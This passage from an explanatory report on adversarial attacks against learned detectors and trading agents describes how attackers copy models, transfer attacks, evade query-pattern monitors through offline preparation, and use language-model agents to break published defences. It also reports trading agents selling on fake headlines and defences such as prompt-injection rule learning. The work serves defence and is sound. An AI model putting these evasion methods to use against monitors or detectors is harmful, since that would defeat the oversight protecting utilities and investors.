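Other teams have followed the same sequence. According to Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a mirror of an early Microsoft and MITRE case file, researchers at Berkeley trained an imitation of commercial translation services and used it to find sentences that made Google Translate and Systran produce wrong or vulgar output. Microsoft's security testers used a valid account to find the model file and training data of an internal Azure service. They prepared their attack offline, then replayed it against the live service. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) concludes that attackers steal a model as a step towards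 evading it.

### What makes an attack transfer

Two models trained for the same task often rely on the same cues, so removing one from the input can cause errors in both. But an attack that exploits a quirk of one model's training usually fails on another.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how well attacks transfer between 60 detectors of faked or manipulated faces. They combined six network designs with two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They then prepared attacks on each detector, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tried them on all the others.

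Attacks built on a surrogate detector succeeded against the target an average of 7% of the time with AutoAttack, and 20% with a Carlini–Wagner attack that Mamede and colleagues optimised to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. AutoAttack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher when the surrogate had exactly the target's network design. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, matching the target's pretraining and training data mattered most, adding 21 and 19 points respectively.

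The averages understate the danger from an attacker with many surrogates. Mamede and colleagues excluded every surrogate that had the target's design or its full set of fake training images, then counted an image as a success if any remaining version worked. The success rate rose to 64%, which is an upper limit because each image had at least 60 versions and an attacker could not know in advance which would work.

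The 64% also shows that tries are far from independent. If each of 60 versions had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would work 95% of the time. Some images evidently resist nearly every surrogate. So if the five tries in the earlier example were variations on one attack, they would succeed less than 83% of the time.

Differences in model design can matter a great deal. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports success rates of about 78% against convolutional networks but only 30–34% against transformers in tests with four surrogates. Adding surrogates helps the attacker because an attack that fools many different models is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success grows in a regular way with the number of surrogates, although with only a few, it depended heavily on which ones the attacker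 chose.

An attacker can also combine surrogates with a few queries to the live system. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), the attacker has 20 surrogates and uses each answer from the live system to adjust how much weight each surrogate gets. Forcing a chosen wrong label took three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

Some published attack success rates are too high because the test was lenient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that a permissive test, combined with a favourable choice of surrogate model, can produce high success rates that overestimate how well attacks actually transfer.

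These measurements come from images, but they suggest that utilities should worry about using the same detector as one another. If a vendor sells one detector to twenty utilities, the detectors share their design, pretraining and much of their data, so an attack prepared on one will probably work on the rest. Shared preprocessing can also help attacks transfer, as Nehemya and colleagues suspected it did between their three price models. If a utility trains its own detector on private data, an attack prepared on someone else's surrogate is less likely to work against it.

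### Monitors that look for repeated tries

In a black-box search, the attacker changes one input slightly, checks the answer, and changes the input again. A stateful monitor looks for this pattern. It stores a short fingerprint of each recent query, designed so that similar inputs have similar fingerprints, and raises an alarm when too many match. On a photo service, a customer who sends 300 nearly identical pictures in an hour stands out.

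The attacker can spread the queries over weeks or many accounts, or alter each one enough to change its fingerprint. A good copy makes this unnecessary, because the 300 similar pictures go to the copy and the service receives only a handful of finished attacks, which can all start from different photographs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who send the target no queries while preparing an attack, so a monitor has no preparatory queries to compare.

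Monitors that flag near-identical inputs also suit critical systems poorly. Consecutive snapshots of a grid are nearly identical when nothing is wrong, and a market maker replaces one order with an almost identical one all day. The defender would have to watch for something rarer, such as a run of inputs that score just below the alarm threshold. A live search along the decision boundary produces many of these, but so does a slowly failing sensor, and an attack prepared offline can avoid them by aiming well inside the safe region.

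Monitoring is still worthwhile where it takes few resources, because it removes the attacker's easiest method. The first row of the table applies to an attacker who has no copy and can't get one.

### Who moves first

In a white-box attack, the defender deploys a model first, and the attacker responds to that exact model. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker who relies on transfer lacks this advantage, because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. An accurate copy lets the attacker respond to the defender's model again.

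Knowing even one fact about the target model, like whether it has a defence, can help an attacker. Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks against image classifiers, using 181 models, and compared surrogates with and without a defence such as adversarial training. On average, the attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended.

On CIFAR-10, undefended surrogates lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 points more than the most effective defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the least effective defended surrogate lowered accuracy by almost 5 points more than the undefended ones. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates and so understated the damage, in the worst case by a factor of 3.73.

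Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a provider can benefit from hiding whether its model has a defence. The benefit is smaller for a provider whose model has one. An attacker who wrongly assumes that the target is undefended loses only about 5 points, so on these figures an operator that has trained its detector adversarially loses little by disclosing this.

Hiding a choice works only while the attacker can't discover it. Suppose an operator has two detectors, A and B. Within the budget, an attacker can fool A on 60% of inputs and B on the same 60%. For half of those inputs, a single change fools both detectors, and for the other half, each detector needs a different change.

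If the operator always runs detector A, an attacker with a copy of A succeeds 60% of the time. Switching to detector B cuts that to at most 30% until the attacker copies B. The operator would then rather go back to A, so neither detector is a stable choice.

Pinot and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Randomization Matters* (2020). If the attacker avoids unnecessary changes to the input and both sides must make fixed choices, at least one side can always do better by switching. They also proved that, under mild conditions on the data, every fixed classifier does worse than some classifier that makes random choices.

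### What random choice gains

Suppose the operator now tosses a coin for each input to choose between detectors A and B. The attacker has copies of both and averages over them, looking for a change that fools both detectors, or one of them if that fails. The attack always works on 30% of inputs and works half the time on another 30%, so its overall success rate is 45%. This is lower than the 60% without the coin toss, but only because the detectors fail in different ways. If a single change could fool both detectors on each of those 60% of inputs, the success rate would still be 60%.

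The gain also depends on how often the attacker has to succeed. An attacker who needs one success and can try five times gets back to a 59% success rate. If the attack has to evade ten checks in a row, with a new toss each time, the success rate falls to about 30%.

An operator could get the same 30% on every check by running both detectors and raising an alarm if either one flags the snapshot. This would raise more false alarms, on up to 2% of normal snapshots if each detector wrongly flags 1%. Random choice keeps the rate at 1%, so it makes most sense where false alarms do a lot of harm and attacks have to last. A trading program that an attacker needs to fool only once benefits much less from random choice.

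Random noise tends to give less protection than varied detectors, since an attacker can average it out. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web shops as images. When the attacker did not know about the defence, adding noise to the image kept the agent's accuracy under attack at 39.6%. When the attacker knew and averaged over two draws of the noise at each step, accuracy fell to 12.1%. With image compression, which involves no randomness, accuracy also fell, from 40.0% to 8.3%. The tests used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are far larger than the uncertainty.

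### Retraining as a moving target

A defender can also try to make the copy go out of date, but ordinary retraining does this slowly. A plant that retrains every week on the last 90 days of readings replaces about 8% of the data each time. The new model has the same design as the old one and nearly the same training data, and attacks transfer best between models this similar.

Bigger changes to the model make the attacker's copy less useful. The defender can switch to another type of network, change the input features, or rotate among several approved models. Each version needs its own testing and, if the operator relies on proofs, its own verification. Rotation also stops helping once the attacker has copied every model in use.

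Proofpoint's newer engine went further by scoring mail differently for each recipient, so scores collected from one recipient's mail would not reliably predict another's. The company said this made the engine immune to the copying method but published no test. The approach needs a steady stream of data about each recipient, and constant updating gives an attacker who poisons the training data more chances to influence the model.

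### Changing the grid itself

Some power lines carry devices that can alter their susceptance, which gives a grid operator an unusual defence. The operator changes the susceptance, gives the new values to the state estimator and keeps them secret. An attacker who still uses the old values then produces readings that are inconsistent under the new ones.

In the three-bus grid described earlier, the attack that raised $P_{12}$ by 0.1 and lowered $P_{23}$ by 0.1 left the test value $J$ at zero. Suppose the operator lowers the susceptance of the line from bus 1 to bus 2 from 10 to 8. Consistent readings now satisfy

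$$P_{13} = 1.25\,P_{12} + P_{23},$$

and the old attack breaks this relation by $0.125 - 0.1 = 0.025$. With meter noise of 0.01, the test value is

$$J = \frac{0.025^2}{0.01^2\,(1.25^2 + 1 + 1)} \approx 1.75 .$$

| Change to the readings | $J$ before | $J$ after |
|---|---|---|
| $P_{12}$ up 0.1, $P_{23}$ down 0.1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| $P_{12}$ up 0.3, $P_{23}$ down 0.3 | 0 | 15.8 |
| $P_{13}$ and $P_{23}$ both up 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

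The alarm threshold is 6.63, so the original attack still goes undetected, but one three times as large triggers the alarm. Before the change, the attacker could falsify these two readings by any amount without detection. Now the limit is about 0.19, or 19 megawatts.

The attack in the last row alters the estimated angle at bus 3 and does not involve the changed line, so it goes undetected at any size. The operator could change a second line to catch it, but with only one spare reading, some other attack would always fit both the old settings and the new ones. Changing all three lines by the same proportion would not catch any attack, because the relation between the readings would stay the same.

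A larger cut in susceptance gives stronger protection but pushes more power onto other lines. Lowering the susceptance to 5 instead of 8 raises the test value for the original attack to 16.7, well over the threshold. With the same generation and demand, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 rises from 50 to 55 megawatts, compared with 51.5 at a susceptance of 8.

If that line can carry only 52 megawatts, the operator has to move 6 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. At an extra \$20 per megawatt-hour, that costs \$120 an hour, or about \$1 million over a year. The same change might cost almost nothing on a line with plenty of spare capacity. The defence is therefore cheapest when the grid is lightly loaded, but an attacker would probably prefer to act when the load is heavier.

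The attacker can learn the new settings too. In this small grid, the attacker could work out the factor of 1.25 from two different snapshots if the meters were perfect, and from more snapshots if they were noisy. Islam and colleagues' attack learned such relations from past readings without a model of the grid. The operator therefore has to change the settings again before the attacker can collect enough new readings, and pay for each change.

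### Automated attack and repair

Offline search still needs someone who can design an attack for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate this work, but language-model agents can now do part of it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the paper and code for published image defences and asked for a program that breaks them. To find the defences, they filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones with code. They got the code running for only 46 of these, which gave 51 working defences. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which implement the same kinds of defence in clean, simple code.

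In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

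The gap between 37% and 87% comes largely from messy research code, which is where the newer model improved. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so 37% is probably well below what they can do now. A company should not count on confusing code to protect its detector.

Automated attackers have also done well against programs that defend computer networks. In *Trident* (2026), language models wrote attack programs and improved them by trial and error. In one simulated network, the scores of four published defenders fell by an average of 628%, which is possible because scores can go far below zero. In a second simulation, the defender lost over 99% of its reward. Earlier tests had pitted these defenders against fixed opponents. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task outperformed much larger general-purpose models, so this kind of attack may not require expensive ones.

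Repair is moving more slowly. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents took turns attacking and repairing the software of a simulated car and a humanoid robot for eight generations. The defenders made sensible repairs, such as adding a way to regain direct control of the car and tightening the robot's checks on incoming data. Each repair restored performance locally, but none made the software robust for long, much as each retrained version of KataGo lost to a new attacker.

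*CAITLYN* (2026) protects language-model agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read. It collects attacks that got through and writes new rules against them. This substantially reduced attack success in three test environments. Some of its rules run without calling a language model, so they add little delay.

Repair of this kind starts from failures that the defender has seen. An attacker with a copy can find failures privately, so the first one the defender logs may be a successful attack. The defender can compensate by running its own attacking agents before release, with the advantage that it can test the real model while the attacker has only an imitation. But the attacker needs only one weakness that the defender missed, and each repair has to work without creating false alarms.

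Automation probably favours the attacker at present when the defence is published or the owner is careless. It could favour a defender who continuously attacks their own model and can deploy a fix within hours. Operators can't deploy fixes that quickly to a relay that needs months of certification before any change.

### Secrecy and designs that survive a leak

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a short key. A learned model makes a poor key because a retrained detector usually resembles its predecessor, whereas the owner of a leaked password can replace it in a minute with an unrelated one. The model's owner may also never learn of a leak, because a thief leaves the original file in place and an attacker who trains a surrogate on simulated readings leaves no trace.

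Secrecy still helps the defender. In the first example, an attacker with the exact model would have succeeded on the first live try, while one whose attacks transferred 5% of the time needed dozens. Withholding the weights, the scores and the training data is easy, and each one withheld makes the attacker's surrogate worse. Secrecy can also keep out people who would have found a flaw, but an operator can limit this problem by giving outside testers full access under contract.

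It is safer to test the detector against an attacker who has the weights first, then use the results to decide what the detector may control. Keeping the weights secret can then add protection that nobody relies on. Khaw and colleagues' substation detector failed only once the attacker knew its weights, so testing it only against attackers without them would have missed the weakness.

Some protections, such as certificates and meters that an intruder can't reach, work just as well after the model leaks. Changing line settings does rely on a secret, but a small one that the operator can replace without retraining anything.

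## Limits, backups and rules outside the model

A fooled model does harm only through the actions that follow from its output, and an operator can limit those actions even if nobody can make the model robust. One reason to do so is that many current defences are backed by experiments but not by proof, according to Vassilev and colleagues, who add that new defences often look powerful until somebody tries an attack their designers had not foreseen. They suggest that organisations that trust models in high-stakes settings may need measures beyond adversarial testing.

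### One false grid reading

The attack that passed the chi-square test on the three-bus grid raises the reading on the line from bus 1 to bus 2 from 20 to 30 megawatts, and lowers the reading on the line from bus 2 to bus 3 from 30 to 20. Suppose these lines can carry 25 and 32 megawatts respectively, and the line between buses 1 and 3 can carry 60. A learned program that adjusts the power stations at buses 1 and 2 then calculates an overload that does not exist. To relieve it, the program issues a command to move 7.5 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2. That would raise the true flow from bus 2 to bus 3 to 32.5 megawatts and overload a line that had been within its limit.

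A hard limit on actions reduces the harm. If the program may move at most 5 megawatts in any hour, the flow from bus 2 to bus 3 reaches only 31.7 megawatts. The limit has to apply to the total moved in the hour, because two moves of 3.75 megawatts would do the same damage as one of 7.5.

An independent measurement can expose the attack. The false readings imply that bus 2 is consuming 10 megawatts, but a billing meter on a separate network shows it supplying 10. The operator could set a rule that if the two differ by more than 5 megawatts, the program loses control of the power stations and they return to the schedule set the day before. The flows would then go back to 20, 50 and 30 megawatts.

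Staff may also have time to step in, since a line can usually carry a small overload for some minutes before it overheats. But the control-room screen shows the falsified estimate, so an engineer's approval of the move adds protection only if the engineer also checks the estimate another way, such as by phoning the power station.

If all of this fails, a protective relay that measures the current in the overloaded line can disconnect it. That protects the line, but bus 3 must then draw all 80 megawatts it needs from bus 1, over a line that can carry only 60. The relay is a last resort because it can turn a small overload into a larger one.

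### When to switch to a simpler controller

A backup controller is a simple program, or a person with a procedure, that keeps a process safe without trying to run it efficiently. In control engineering, the Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, a simple backup and a rule for switching between them. The rule has to trigger the switch early enough for the backup to keep the process safe.

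Suppose a tank can safely hold a pressure of 10 bar. At worst, a fooled model could raise the pressure by 0.2 bar per second, the backup needs 3 seconds to take over, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 bar. The latest safe point to switch is

$$p_{\text{switch}} = 10 - 0.2 \times 3 - 0.1 = 9.3 \text{ bar}.$$

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or how an attacker fooled it. But if the plant runs most efficiently at 9.2 bar, ordinary fluctuations will keep triggering the switch, and the operator must either accept that or run at a lower pressure. Control may also flip back and forth unless the rule for switching back is stricter, for instance requiring a pressure below 8.8 bar and an engineer's approval.

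The calculation depends on the pressure reading, so an attacker who holds that reading at 9 bar defeats both the model and the switching rule. Suppose the model and its backup each fail in 1% of attacks. If the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of attacks. If a tenth of each one's failures came from a shared cause, such as the same sensor, both would fail in about 0.11%, or eleven times as often. An attacker who looks for the shared cause will defeat both much more often. A mechanical relief valve is a better last layer than a second program fed by the same sensor, because it opens under pressure and needs no reading.

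Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommend this kind of design for operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to set thresholds at which a process reverts to conventional automation or manual control. It also suggests checking a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or what staff can see and hear.

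### Human approval and rehearsed shutdown

Human approval works best for actions that are large, unusual or hard to undo. If one recommendation in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to stay alert. CISA advises limiting a model's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice when a model controls equipment directly. It also warns that staff who rely on a model lose the skills they need when it fails.

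Stopping a system takes practice too. In August 2012, a faulty software update caused the US broker Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over \$460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked correctly.

A shutdown plan should name who may stop the model and what takes over. For a trading program, the plan also has to cover the shares the firm still holds, because cancelling pending orders does not sell them. A plant may need its controller to keep running until the process reaches a safe state. CISA advises updating existing safety procedures and incident plans to cover a model's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it.

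Every automatic halt also gives an attacker a new target. Someone who can't make a model act wrongly may still be able to trigger the halt by falsifying the billing meter in the grid example or by pushing down a share price.

### Trading agents without outside limits

Designers of trading agents have mostly left such controls out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) used a checklist called FARSIGHT to rate 15 published designs that trade using language models. None of the design papers described a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used design, took more than four minutes per decision in its fastest configuration, so a halt that waits for the model would come too late. None of the papers described a system that both records where each news item came from and requires a second source.

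Seven of the designs had released code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. A stop-loss sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. In one release, the stop-loss was a number the model wrote into its own report. In another, it was a function the program never called. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

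None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits do no harm until somebody connects the code to an account. People are connecting similar systems to accounts. The US broker Robinhood reported that agents were trading in more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026.

Wang and Saxena then tested how three language models react to news. Each model managed 300 shares and saw recent prices, its profit or loss and, in half the cases, an unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash sold in every case with the headline, and GPT-5.6-Luna sold in 77% of them. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

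The models also read four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models always sold on the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex \$2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna nearly always held its shares after the false Associated Press tweet of 2013 and a false report in 2023 of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually replying that the news needed confirmation. Gemini's caution about the tweet seems to have come from memory. It sold 28% of the time when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, and 96% when the text said "the President". Such memory would not help against a real attacker, who would write a new hoax.

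### One headline and 400 agents

To find out what happens when many agents react alike, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one stock whose true value stays at \$100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below \$100. Each agent starts with 300 shares, decides once every four minutes at its own point in the cycle, and buys or sells as often as the real language model did in the same situation. An agent that sells puts its whole holding into one order. The fake headline reaches 14 of every 15 agents. When the simulation has no agents, the headline lowers the price by only 0.1%.

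With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it caused one in 92% of runs, and with 400 agents of any of the three models, it caused one in every run. The price typically recovered within minutes, but investors whose agents had sold near the bottom did not get their money back.

Speed explains much of this. When an ordinary program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, it sells 200 a second, and the value traders buy them at a price about \$2.50 lower. Four hundred agents hold the same number of shares but sell most of them within four minutes, or nearly 500 a second. At the same ratio, that would lower the price by about \$6. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6%, probably because each sale moves the price up to five times as much once prices become volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed that effect, 200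 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did in every run.

They tried three controls outside the language model:

- A halt freezes new orders for ten minutes when the price drops unusually far within one minute.
- Hard limits cap each holding at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position.
- A second-source rule blocks any trade on a headline that no other source confirms.

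The table shows the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the middle column, a program sells 120,000 shares and nobody attacks. In the last column, a larger sale causes a crash like the one in May 2010.

| Controls | Fake headline | Large sale | Crash like 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
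| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

One of these agents might respond to the fake headline by ordering a sale of 300 shares worth \$30,000. A broker's credit check would pass the order, because the customer owns the shares. The second-source rule would block it unless another outlet had copied the story. In that case, the halt would block it once other agents' sales had pushed the price down, and the hard limits would stop the agent if it had already lost \$900. If the story had been copied and the agent was among the first to sell, none of these last three checks would stop it, but the price would still be close to \$100 and the customer would lose little. A rule that the customer must approve any sale above \$10,000 would also work, since somebody who holds shares for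 months can wait an hour for confirmation.

The hard limits must stop the agent from trading without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced these limits with a stop-loss that sold shares at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of forced sales pushed more agents past their own triggers.

The simulation also included a safeguard used by US exchanges. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% above or below its average over the previous five minutes. This pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average falls along with the price. For example, if a share falls steadily from \$100 to \$92 over four minutes, its five-minute average drops to \$96.80. The lower edge of the band is then \$91.96, which the price hasn't reached.

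The number of agents needed to crash the market depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated share is thinly traded, and crashing a market five times deeper took about 1,500 agents. The agents also act on the same cycle. When each made decisions on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs and 600 did so in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented a crash with 200 agents but not with 400. The danger from many similar agents therefore seems to hold under different assumptions, but the figure of 400 does not apply to any real share.

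### False halts and lost trades

A few ordinary trades close together can trigger the halt in this simulation, because one agent's sale of 300 shares moves the price by 12 cents in calm conditions. In an hour with no attack, the halt stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents, because Gemini agents trade more. Requiring a larger price drop cut these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still gave good protection.

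To test whether a halt traps investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their customers ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. That result relies on value traders who know what the share is worth, and real investors may not.

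The second-source rule is the weakest of the three controls in practice. A crash still occurred in 88% of runs when half of the 400 agents wrongly accepted the headline as confirmed. The real hoaxes came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, so they would probably all have passed a check of only the source's name.

Controls on individual orders have drawbacks of their own. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) placed gates between an agent and a simulated exchange. A gate checks an order before it reaches the market, whereas a detector looks for suspicious patterns afterwards. Two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were given legitimate tasks, such as market making, and triggered alerts only by accidentally trading with themselves. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without a gate. A one-sentence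 reminder about conduct in its prompt cut that to 2, and a gate cut it to none.

The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15%. Most of the rejections came from a limit on how many price levels the agent could use at once, and only 9 of 89 came from the cap on its total orders. An operator who records the reason for each rejection can find and loosen a rule like the price-level limit, which blocks a lot of trading and may prevent little harm.

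A gate can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the gate caps an agent's orders at 20 lots and the detector raises an alarm at 30. The alarm can never sound, so a lack of alarms doesn't show whether the agent behaves well.

Nandi and colleagues then used a search program to look for manipulative order patterns. A gate that checks orders one at a time would reject an order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each, so they also capped the total. In the main tests, capping it at twice the normal depth reduced the manipulator's best gain from moving the price by roughly 40%. When only orders near the best price could move the market, the reduction was between 0 and 24%. Halving the cap curbed manipulation more, but almost entirely shut out a large legitimate market maker.

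The patterns that the search found triggered none of the rule-based alerts in 2,400 test sessions. A learned detector flagged all 2,400 sessions, but it had been trained on patterns of the same kind, and it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of the legitimate market maker.

### Binding rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to resist these attacks, but the duty does not apply yet. Article 15, in the text adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Designers must address attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate, and may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy. Article 14 requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a safe halt.

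These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, but not every model in a control room is a safety component. A recital to the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity, which may exempt a detector whose sole task is to find falsified readings. The annex's financial entries cover credit scoring and insurance, not trading.

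Trading is already subject to older rules. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, whether a person or an agent produced the order. In the EU, a regulation called RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to keep a kill function that can cancel all their unfilled orders. Wang and Saxena point out that the 15 academic designs fall below this standard.

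Neither rule would necessarily have prevented the simulated crash, because each sale was small and the seller owned the shares. Rule 15c3-5 also does not prescribe the caps on total orders that Nandi and colleagues tested. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has said that its existing rules cover generative AI, so a firm must supervise an agent's trading as it would any other trading.

Grid operators must follow security rules written for control systems in general. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover access to important systems, network boundaries, software changes and recovery plans. The EU adopted a cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity flows in 2024. Such rules make it harder for an intruder to reach meters or steal a model. But they apply to a learned model much as they do to other software, so an operator could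 comply without testing the model on adversarial examples.

### Voluntary guidance

The joint guidance on operational technology and the NIST taxonomy both state that following them is voluntary. The joint guidance goes further than the binding rules in some respects. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, and advises owners to first consider whether an established method would do the job. It also notes that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

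An operator can make some of this advice binding through its contracts with vendors. CISA recommends requiring vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, to report signs that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the operator switch AI features off. The last term is the most important for a utility that buys a relay with a built-in model, because the utility cannot fall back to conventional protection unless it can disable the model.
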